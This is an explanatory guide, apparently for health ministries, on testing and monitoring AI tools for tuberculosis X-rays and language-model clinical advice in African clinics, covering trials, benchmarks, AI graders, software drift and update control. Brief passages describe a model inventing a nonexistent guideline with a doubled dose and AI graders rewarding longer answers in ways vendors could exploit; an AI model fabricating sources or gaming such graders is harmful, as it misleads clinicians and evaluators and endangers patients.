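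African countries are working on common rules for health data. allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026), a release from Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, reports that African Union member states validated the framework in October. It is meant to guide national laws and let countries share health data across borders while each keeps control of its own, which could eventually help neighbours run a joint study. Africa CDC still has to finalise the text, and it expects the African Union to consider it in 2027. For now, a ministry planning a study has to follow its national law, such as Kenya's Data Protection Act and its 2023 Digital Health Act.

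It helps to decide before the study begins who may reuse the images. If the consent form covers only one study of one product, the university may have to recruit new patients for the next study. A form that also allows future tests of medical software, under the same protections, costs nothing extra.

### When there is no money for sputum tests

Many programmes will never run a full study. Stop TB Partnership describes four ways to set a threshold, ranging from "set and forget", the least demanding, to WHO's full study, the most demanding. The two in between are to react to problems as they appear and to adjust the threshold in planned rounds.

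*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening truck that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before the CAD4TB software arrived, radiologists on the truck had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. The team ran the software on the stored images and found that a threshold of 25 would have referred the same share.

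The software referred 37.5% of people screened in its first two weeks, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, it was referring 32.6%, and 4.9% of everyone screened had a positive Xpert result. After consulting staff, the team raised the threshold to 32. Referrals fell below 25%, and the share of everyone screened who had a positive result fell to 4.2%.

This method is cheap and keeps the laboratory from being overwhelmed, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A radiologist and the software can each refer 35 out of 100 people but choose different people. The fall from 4.9% to 4.2% could mean that the higher threshold missed seven cases in every 1,000 people, or that the truck had moved to streets with less tuberculosis. People with low scores gave sputum only if they had symptoms, so the programme can't tell from its records which explanation is correct.

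Radiologists' labels are another common substitute for a reference standard. According to WHO's draft, agreement studies without a reference standard are not sufficient evidence from a vendor. They are still better than nothing for a ministry, especially if the software disagrees with the radiologists so often that something is obviously wrong.

With a tiny budget, it is better to run the software on X-rays of about 50 local patients who already have confirmed tuberculosis, which requires no new sputum tests. If the software flags only 32 of them at the vendor's threshold, its sensitivity is 64%, with a confidence interval of about 49% to 77%, and the ministry can reject that threshold at once. A good result proves much less, because patients already diagnosed by a clinic are usually easier to detect.

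If the ministry can then afford 300 tests, it should use them on randomly chosen people whom the software didn't flag. If none of the 300 has tuberculosis, the true rate in that group is probably below 1%. There could still be up to 35 missed cases among 3,500 unflagged people. If the software had found 90 cases, it could therefore be missing more than a quarter of all cases, but probably not half.

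## Checking language models that give clinical advice

A CAD product gives one score for each X-ray, which an evaluator can compare with a sputum culture. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to reply to whatever people type. If a nurse asks about a feverish child, it may write several paragraphs that give the right diagnosis but the wrong dose, and leave out the advice to send the child to hospital. Two good doctors might also give different answers, so there is often no single correct answer to compare the reply with.

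There is no single threshold either. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which sends clinicians' notes to a language model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. When early versions gave too many red alerts, Penda changed the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each patient's notes. The results therefore depend on the prompt and the rest of the product, so testing the model alone isn't enough.

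Health workers may type in Swahili, Kinyarwanda or English full of local abbreviations, and a model that is accurate in one language may not be accurate in another. It may also answer the same question differently the next time, or give convincing reasons for a wrong answer. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) describes an invented case in which a model recommends twice the correct dose of a blood thinner and quotes a guideline that doesn't exist. A busy doctor may not check the dose or the guideline. Many of these models run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change one without anybody at the clinic knowing.

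### AI Consult in Nairobi

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult, a tool it had built using OpenAI's GPT-4o, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Most of the researchers worked for Penda, which ran the rollout, or for OpenAI, which paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting.

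OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18 |
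| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. That is a useful improvement, but nearly half of the visits still had errors.

The study did not find that patients in the AI group recovered better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, and the difference could easily be chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' satisfaction may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%).

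How the tool was designed and introduced mattered as much as the model. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda made the tool faster, adjusted its prompts, coached clinicians and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The larger reductions in the table come from the following seven weeks. A ministry that bought access to the same model without doing this work shouldn't expect the same results.

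Clinicians with AI Consult also wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. The physicians saw only the notes, so better note-writing may explain some of the apparent improvement in care.

### Examination questions and local cases

The cheapest test is a multiple-choice medical exam, because a program can grade the model's answers against a key. But each question supplies all the relevant facts and the possible answers, which a patient doesn't. If the exam is public, the model may also have learned the answers during training. A high score therefore shows little about the model's advice in a clinic, though a poor score is a good reason to reject a model.

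Local clinicians can write more realistic cases and grade the model's answers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases, sampled from 7,606 written by 145 Kenyan nurses. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians graded the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, without being told who had written each answer.

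The models scored higher than the doctors on nine criteria. For following medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. For including critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68.

These gaps probably exaggerate the models' advantage. The researchers asked the doctors to advise a nurse. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and their handwritten answers had a median length of 100 words. They prompted the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, and the models' median answer lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer can include more of the facts that graders look for, and its length may reveal that a model wrote it. A short answer could still be more useful to a nurse with a queue of patients.

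The graders often disagreed, too. Their kappa, the measure of agreement from the prostate study, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 depending on the criterion and who had written the answer. The general formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the Penda study, physicians grading visits found treatment errors in about half of them, so two graders would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. Their kappa for these errors was 0.22, which means they actually agreed about 61% of the time. Disagreement like this doesn't favour either group if the graders are properly blinded, but it makes any verdict on a single visit unreliable.

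Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. They tested five models and local clinicians, with answers in English and Kinyarwanda. According to Mwaniki and colleagues, the models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the clinicians on a five-point scale, and their scores were 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English.

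Grading answers costs far more than generating them. In the Kenyan study, generating an answer cost at most two cents for the models with itemised costs. The Rwandan graders earned about $9.17 per answer, so grading 500 answers once would cost about $4,600. Even if none of the 500 were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 0.6%. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so that rate could mean six dangerous answers daily.

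A developer can also use local questions for training. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, trained a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained version scored 4.9% better overall than the original. HelpMum's own staff ran the comparison. The better score also doesn't show that the advice is safe enough to use, since both models could be unsafe.

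### Reading real consultations

Real notes contain mistakes, gaps and abbreviations that a written case may not. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations at Penda from July to September 2024. Clinicians were then using an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when they clicked a button.

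A ministry could copy much of the method. Penda advertised for licensed Kenyan doctors and chose 30 from 162 applicants. The doctors attended a half-day workshop and graded 30 practice records, and the researchers checked their grades against agreed answers. A second doctor independently read a random 10% of the study records. The researchers aimed for 1,500 records so that they could measure a 2% rate to within 1 percentage point. The formula for a local accuracy study gives 753, which they doubled to allow for similarities between records.

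The doctors judged that 99% of the model's answers mostly or fully followed local guidelines, but that 7.8% contained potentially harmful advice. A buyer who saw only the first figure would get a much better impression of the tool than one who saw both. In 3.4% of consultations, the model invented or misread something. It expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

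Harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 58% of cases, while clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk. This comparison may exaggerate how readily clinicians followed bad advice. An audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left those notes unchanged could appear to have followed the model. Ten of the 37 cases came from one reviewer, which shows how much a single strict grader can affect a small count.

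A more basic weakness of notes is that they contain only what the health worker asked about and wrote down. If the worker never asked about pain when urinating, a plan can fit the notes and still be wrong for the patient.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, funded by the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms.

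Health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of consultations, and they changed the prescription in 54%. But the physicians who graded the plans saw little improvement. In the 491 consultations with properly randomised grading, they found an error in about 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by less than one percentage point. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from about 38% to 36%.

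The researchers also asked doctors from a local university and teaching hospital to grade plans for 59 of the patients from the written records:

| | Doctors who read the records | Physicians who had examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's feedback | 16 points lower | 4 points lower, possibly chance |
| Thought the revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
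| Thought the original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

The record readers clearly preferred the revised plans, while the physicians who had examined the patients did not. The researchers chose the 59 cases for large estimated harms or large changes between plans, so the patients weren't typical. The record readers may also have been right in some cases. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the record readers, who were more highly trained, may have known more about its long-term risks.

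The laboratory results only weakly support the more favourable view. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests (48% of patients, down from 52%) but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They missed about as many cases of each condition as before.

Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so having a person approve the advice provided little protection against bad suggestions.

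A second examination costs much more than reading a note because it needs a physician in the clinic and takes more of the patient's time. Audio recordings may be a cheaper way to recover what the notes leave out. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models for assisting community health workers* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record community health workers' consultations in two Rwandan districts.

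### A trial that followed patients

Only a comparison of patients treated with and without a tool can show whether it improves their outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the largest African trial of this kind, sponsored by the non-profit health organisation PATH, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. From April to July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, AI Consult.

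Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis. Two of them judged each case independently, and a third settled any disagreement that discussion couldn't resolve.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

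The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics with many patients in the AI group, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

In the same trial, a review of notes from 2,000 consultations found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. These grades may reflect an improvement in care too small to show up in treatment failures, or they may mostly reflect better writing. A buyer who looked only at the grades would conclude that the tool worked well.

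The trial could have missed a real benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice that clinicians may ignore. By a similar calculation, detecting a fall to 1.6% would require more than 50,000 patients. Some clinicians without the tool may also have learned from it earlier, since the trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended. On the other hand, Penda has good computers, laboratories and regular training, so a rural public clinic might be less able to act on the advice.

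The evidence on harm is fairly reassuring, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare, serious harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. The expert panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Using the model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. These figures don't include the cost of building the tool, connecting it to medical records or training staff. The trial required thousands of phone calls, physicians to judge the results and a safety board. Few ministries could afford such a trial for every product.

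The trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April 2025, but the paper describes the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, so either the model changed during the trial or the description is imprecise. None of the studies described here tested a model released in 2026, so a ministry buying now would probably get a model that none of them tested. Newer models may well be better, but better answers to written cases haven't yet been proven to benefit patients.

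The evidence also comes largely from an overlapping group of researchers. Penda staff helped write all three studies of AI Consult, and Mateen, the critic of prequalification, is an author of the trial, the record review, and the Kenyan and Rwandan benchmarks. The Nigerian study is valuable partly because a separate team ran it.

### AI systems as graders

Another language model can grade an answer for a few cents. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between AI graders and experts in many settings, but the agreement varied widely by task, model and grading instructions.

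High raw agreement between AI graders and people can be misleading. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which AI graders agreed with people on 68% to 99% of safety ratings for medical answers. If most answers were safe, a grader that approved everything would usually agree with people but catch no dangerous answers, the same problem as with the accuracy figure in the tuberculosis brochure. A ministry should ask what share of the dangerous answers the grader found.

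The most relevant test for an African buyer used answers from the Rwandan benchmark. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI graders with six Rwandan clinicians, who discussed large disagreements before settling their scores. An AI grader counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was reliably within 0.2 points of theirs.

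| Grader | Overall scores compared with clinicians | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Preference for longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.1-Opus | Close | 4 | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | More lenient | 3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | Much harsher | 2 | 1.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Much more lenient | 1 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | More lenient | 0 | 1.98 |

The last column shows the factor by which the odds of a higher score were multiplied for each standard deviation of extra length, where 1 means no preference. The clinicians' figure was 1.20. Three of the AI graders favored length much more strongly, so a vendor could raise its scores from them by making its product's answers longer.

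Combining several graders raised the number of matched criteria only to five. Most graders' scores also differed more from the clinicians' scores when the answers were in Kinyarwanda.

Every AI grader gave nearly perfect scores for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians found some bias. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.53 between two AI graders but 0.22 between an AI grader and a clinician. Agreement among AI graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. They may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

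Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful. Thirty contain errors that most models can detect, such as an impossible dose. The other 20 are harmful because the tested model lacks local facts, such as which oxygen levels are normal at high altitude, and the AI grader lacks them too. The grader detects 27 of the first 30 and none of the other 20, so it reports a rate of 2.7% when the true rate is 5%. If the developer then fixes those 27 answers, the grader will report no harmful answers, although 23 remain.

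The Penda study may have a milder version of this problem. The measured reduction in treatment errors from AI Consult was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 graded the notes and 12.7% when physicians did. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the model inside AI Consult, and clinicians had revised their notes in response to AI Consult's feedback. Korom and colleagues themselves suggest that this could have inflated the result. But the AI graders agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, so their grades weren't random.

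Disagreement with clinicians also doesn't prove an AI grader wrong. The Rwandan clinicians strongly preferred answers written by other people, even though the researchers designed the grading to compare quality. Williams and colleagues point out that a model might sometimes disagree because it is closer to the truth.

Asking the grader more specific questions may help. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, the grader checks each answer against yes-or-no criteria that doctors wrote for that case, such as whether the answer includes the right dose. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1, as the grader, matched doctors on all 34 types of criteria. A ministry could ask its own clinicians to write such criteria, then add known local errors to some answers and count how many the grader catches.

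An AI grader that agrees poorly with local clinicians does little to reduce the number of human gradings needed. If the correlation between its grades and theirs is about 0.25, prediction-powered inference would reduce the number by only about 6%. The AI grader is more useful for finding suspicious answers among thousands, provided clinicians also read a random sample of the answers it approves.

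### What Aira's certificate covers

In September 2026, Qure.ai, the company that makes qXR, announced that its clinical decision support system Aira had received a class IIb CE certificate. Its press release, *Qure.ai's Clinical Decision Support System Aira Among World's First*, describes a product for primary care in emerging economies. According to the company, Aira turns consultations and paper records into digital records, gives health workers recommendations from national guidelines, and works in local languages and with unreliable internet connections.

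Class IIb is a risk category. It reflects how much harm a wrong output could do, and therefore how closely the product needs checking before sale, but it isn't a score for accuracy. The company's chief executive says the certificate "validates our clinical decision support". A ministry still has to ask what the assessors examined:

- Does the certificate cover turning speech into notes, or only the recommendations that follow? A perfect recommendation engine can still give bad advice if the software mishears a symptom or dose.
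- Which languages did the tests include, and did the speakers sound like the ministry's own patients and nurses?
- Which country's guidelines did the tests use, and who updates them?
- Does a language model write the recommendations, and if so, which model and prompt did the assessors examine?
- Has anyone compared patients treated with and without Aira?

If Aira supported ten languages and five countries' guidelines, there would be 50 combinations to test. Good results in Hindi with Indian guidelines would be weak evidence of how well it works in Swahili with Kenyan ones.

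A ministry also can't assume that its own regulator will ask these questions. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope for the trial, although this tool too advised clinicians on diagnosis and treatment.

Before relying on Aira's advice, a ministry could ask Qure.ai to run Aira in shadow mode, as Penda did with AI Consult for its comparison group. In this mode, the software processes real consultations but doesn't show its advice to the clinician, and local doctors grade the advice afterwards. Somebody should check the most urgent alerts the same day. At Penda, the hidden tool raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, but the clinician couldn't see them, and the patient died.

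## Detecting decline and changed versions after purchase

A product that passed a local study can become less accurate later, which researchers call drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a test of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, 91% of which got worse over time. It adds that this figure doesn't estimate how many pathology products will get worse. The main causes of drift are changes in the patients or equipment while the software stays the same, and changes the vendor makes to the software.

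### Changed machines and changed software

Changing the X-ray machine may change how often Google's breast-screening software flags women. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran one version of the software on stored mammograms from five British screening services. It flagged 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those X-rayed on a newer Hologic model. These were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap.

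The researchers, several of whom work at Google, then ran the same version on new patients at 12 London sites, without letting it affect their care. They had set the threshold using images from about 2016, and the new patients came in late 2023 and early 2024. After two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so the software still ranked women well but the threshold was wrong. With a higher threshold, it flagged 6.7% and 10.0%.

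*CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of CAD4TB on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. Versions 6 and 7 had almost the same AUC (0.79 and 0.80), but the median score fell from 35 to 11. At a threshold of 40, version 6 would have sent 45.9% of people for a sputum test and missed 11 of the 99 cases, while version 7 would have sent 10.3% and missed 33. A programme that installed the vendor's update without changing its threshold would therefore have missed three times as many cases.

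Lunit's scores, by contrast, rose with a new version. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The median score was 0.35 with the old version and 0.61 with the new one. At the old threshold of 0.217, the new version would have required 36% more sputum tests and found 17 more cases. At a threshold of 0.480, it would have found as many cases as the old version with 4% more tests.

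A ministry shouldn't refuse every update, because some updates improve performance. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used 12,890 X-rays and found that newer versions of both CAD4TB and qXR ranked patients significantly better than their predecessors.

### Signals in the clinic's own records

A clinic can't measure sensitivity from week to week, but it already produces four figures that can reveal a problem:

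| Weekly figure | Failure it can reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | A new scoring scale, a wrong threshold setting or a new machine | More people with tuberculosis came |
| Median and spread of the scores | A change in scale that has not yet moved many people across the threshold | The patients were older or younger than usual |
| Share of images rejected | A faulty machine or a badly trained operator | A new version has a stricter quality check |
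| Share of flagged patients whom the laboratory confirms | Many more false alarms, or a fault in the laboratory | Tuberculosis became rarer |

The clinic should also keep a log of its equipment, because these figures may not reveal that a machine is new. In the test on mammograms, score tracking often failed to detect a new machine. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, suggests recording what the images are like when a hospital accepts a product, then watching for changes from that baseline.

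Image files already contain much of the information. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* used data stored in them to compare 498 British machines and found that processing software and settings varied between sites and over time. The audit didn't measure how this variation affected any AI product. A technician could extract the same details from a clinic's X-rays once a month.

### When the confirmation rate misleads

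The share of flagged patients with confirmed tuberculosis seems like the best of the four figures, because it uses laboratory results. But in both of the updates to tuberculosis software, it moved in the wrong direction:

| At an unchanged threshold | CAD4TB 6 | CAD4TB 7 | Lunit, older | Lunit, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 4,550 | 1,020 | 1,568 | 2,138 |
| Cases found | 88 | 66 | 253 | 270 |
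| Share of flagged people confirmed | 1.9% | 6.5% | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Cases missed | 11 | 33 | 27 | 10 |

After the CAD4TB update, a manager would have seen the confirmation rate triple and might have taken this as an improvement. A threshold copied from another study can mislead in the same way. The manager of the Lunit programme would have seen the confirmation rate fall even though the software was missing fewer people.

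The flag rate would have exposed both updates, but it doesn't catch everything. Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 people each quarter, and a new outreach campaign starts to bring in people with early tuberculosis that the software can't detect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 50 | 65 |
| People flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Cases found among them | 45 | 45 |
| Cases missed | 5 | 20 |

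The software still flags 30% of the clinic's patients and the laboratory still confirms tuberculosis in 15% of them, but sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 69%. The change is visible only among the 700 people the software didn't flag, where the share with tuberculosis has risen from 0.7% to 2.9%.

The clinic therefore has to keep testing some unflagged people after the first local study, choosing them at random and scaling up the results in the same way. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that software has classified as normal. These readings are cheaper than sputum tests if a radiologist is available, but less reliable.

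### A control chart for the flag rate

A control chart is a graph of one figure over time, with limits that show how far it should vary by chance. To make one for the flag rate, the clinic needs a baseline, such as the average over the 20 weeks after the local study. If the baseline share is p and the clinic screens n people a week, the limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a clinic that screens 200 people a week and flags 30% of them, the square root is about 3.2 percentage points, so the limits are 20.3% and 39.7%. Staff should investigate any week when the software flags 40 people or fewer, or 80 or more. The CAD4TB update would almost certainly have set off an alarm in its first week, because the new rate was 10.3% and the lower limit would have been about 35%, given a baseline of 45.9% and 200 patients a week.

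With limits set at three standard deviations, chance alone causes an alarm at a given clinic about once every 370 weeks, or seven years. A ministry with 100 clinics would get about 14 false alarms a year, which one official could handle. With limits at two standard deviations, it would get about 250, and staff would probably start ignoring them.

Wide limits make small changes harder to detect. If the true flag rate rose from 30% to 35%, the weekly chart would raise an alarm in only about 8% of weeks. A second chart that combined four weeks of data would have limits of about 25% and 35%, and would have about a 50% chance of catching the same change each month.

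The formula assumes that similar people come every week. Kelly and colleagues saw substantial week-to-week variation in London, and a van that visits a market one week and a prison the next will have even more. The van needs a separate chart for each kind of site, or limits based on how much the rate varied during the baseline weeks. The baseline itself should stay fixed until somebody has a reason to change it. If the clinic recalculates it every month, the limits will follow a slow decline and the alarm may never sound.

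After an alarm, staff can work through these steps:

1. Check the count, the threshold setting and the version number on the screen.
2. Rerun ten practice X-rays whose scores the clinic recorded when it installed the software. If the scores differ, the software or its settings have changed. If they are identical, the cause is more likely to be the patients or the X-ray machine.
3. Compare the machine, its settings and the operator with the log, and the patients' ages and histories with those in the baseline weeks.
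4. If the flag rate has fallen, test extra unflagged patients while the search continues. If it has risen, warn the laboratory.
5. Change the threshold only after finding the cause.

One shortcut is to go straight to the last step and pick a threshold that restores the old flag rate. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) automated this for new scanners in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. If 70% of scores on the old scanner were below 50, and 70% of scores on the new one are below 35, the method converts a new score of 35 to 50. On one type of mammography scanner, this raised sensitivity plus specificity minus one from 0.30 to 0.65. Images from 250 patients were enough, without any diagnoses.

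The method works well when only the images have changed. But it keeps the share of patients flagged roughly constant, so if tuberculosis doubled in the district, the method would remove the increase as if it were an error. A clinic could reasonably use it if it has just replaced its X-ray machine, but shouldn't if it doesn't know why its flag rate rose.

### Sentinel clinics

Few hospitals monitor their AI products thoroughly. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own algorithms into use in radiology, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that few reports of practical experience have been published. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the usual monitoring methods as manual, reactive and often dependent on confirmed diagnoses. A poor country can't do this monitoring in every clinic, but it could equip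 a few sentinel clinics to do it for the rest.

Suppose five clinics each test the sputum of eight randomly chosen unflagged patients a week. That makes 520 tests a quarter, which would cost about $6,800 at $13 each. If 0.7% of unflagged people had tuberculosis, as in the invented clinic before its outreach campaign, the five clinics would expect to find about four cases a quarter. If the share rose to 2.9%, they would expect 15. An alarm set at nine cases would catch this rise in about 96% of quarters, and would go off falsely in between 1% and 2% of quarters without it. A single clinic, with 104 tests and an alarm set at three cases, would catch the rise in only 57% of quarters.

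Testing unflagged people works much less well where tuberculosis is rare. In the South African data, the CAD4TB update raised the share of unflagged people who had known tuberculosis from only 0.2% to 0.4%, so 520 tests would have found one or two cases with either version. A community screening programme has to rely more on its flag rate and on tests of each new version.

Sentinel clinics can also give false reassurance. Problems with old X-ray machines won't show up at a clinic with a new machine and a careful technician, so the sentinel group should include a mobile van and at least one clinic with typical equipment. Every other clinic still needs its own chart.

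Accuracy in particular groups takes longer to check. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, which takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations to find. Tuberculosis programmes would need a similar number of cases, so a ministry should combine several years of sentinel results before deciding whether the software has become less accurate for people with HIV.

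### Testing each new version

The clinic should store the full version number and the threshold with every score. Exporting these automatically is safer than typing them. Even Codlin and colleagues' paper gives the newer Lunit version as 3.9.0.1 in some places and 3.9.1.0 in another.

Vendors seldom explain what an update changes. Fehr and colleagues report that developers have treated this information as proprietary, so a programme can't tell whether an update makes the software faster or changes how it reads X-rays. Nguyen and colleagues recommend rechecking a product after any substantive update. A ministry that can't tell which updates are substantive should check them all.

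The cheapest check uses a stored set of local X-rays with sputum results, such as the images from the first local study. The university that holds them runs the old version again to confirm that it gives the same scores as before, then runs the new one. Because both versions read the same X-rays, any difference must come from the software or its settings. The ministry might accept an update if, at some threshold, the new version finds at least as many of the stored cases as the old one and flags no more than 5% more people. The new Lunit version would pass at a threshold of 0.480, since it found the same 253 cases and flagged 4.1% more people.

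Codlin and colleagues say their collection can't determine the best threshold for a real programme, because most people in it had X-rays that a radiologist had already judged suspicious for tuberculosis. Stored images also become outdated as clinics buy new machines. The ministry should add recent images each year. It should also install each update in the sentinel clinics a few weeks before the other clinics, to see whether the flag rate there matches the prediction.

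*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a named approver, a record of what happened and a plan for going back to the old version. The ministry can go back only if the vendor still supports the old version, and can test an update in advance only if it knows the update is coming, both of which depend on the contract.

If the software runs on the vendor's servers, it can change without a new version number. A clinic can check for such changes by submitting the same ten practice X-rays every week and comparing the scores. It should not use images from the secret test set. This check is harder for a language model, whose answers can vary even when the model has not changed. Local clinicians would have to grade enough answers from before and after a suspected change to distinguish a real decline from ordinary variation.

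### What an American change plan offers

Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed the FDA to agree to updates in advance through predetermined change control plans. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the vendor submit a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA can also require the plan to include performance standards and a duty to notify when the changed device doesn't work as intended.

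The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) says that changes must stay within the product's original purpose and that the plan should prevent the release of any change that fails its tests. A change may apply to every copy of the product or differ between sites, and the software may make it automatically. If a vendor adapts its product to each site, two clinics could have the same product but different models, and a neighbouring country's study might not apply to either.

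An importing country can learn from a vendor's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) which parts of the product the vendor expects to change and how it will test them. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA recommends that vendors update their labelling and public documents to show when and how they made each change and how they told users. A ministry can compare any published dates with the version on its own computers. It can also ask for the full plan, but the vendor doesn't have to provide it unless local law or a contract requires it.

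A ministry in another country can't enforce the plan. The FDA's guidance is non-binding, and the agency's legal powers protect American users. A vendor could also follow its plan and still cause harm abroad. Suppose the plan allows any new version that reaches 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on the vendor's test images. The vendor retrains the model, the new version produces lower scores, and the vendor meets both targets by lowering its recommended threshold from 40 to 20. A clinic abroad that had set its own threshold at 40 would now miss many more patients.

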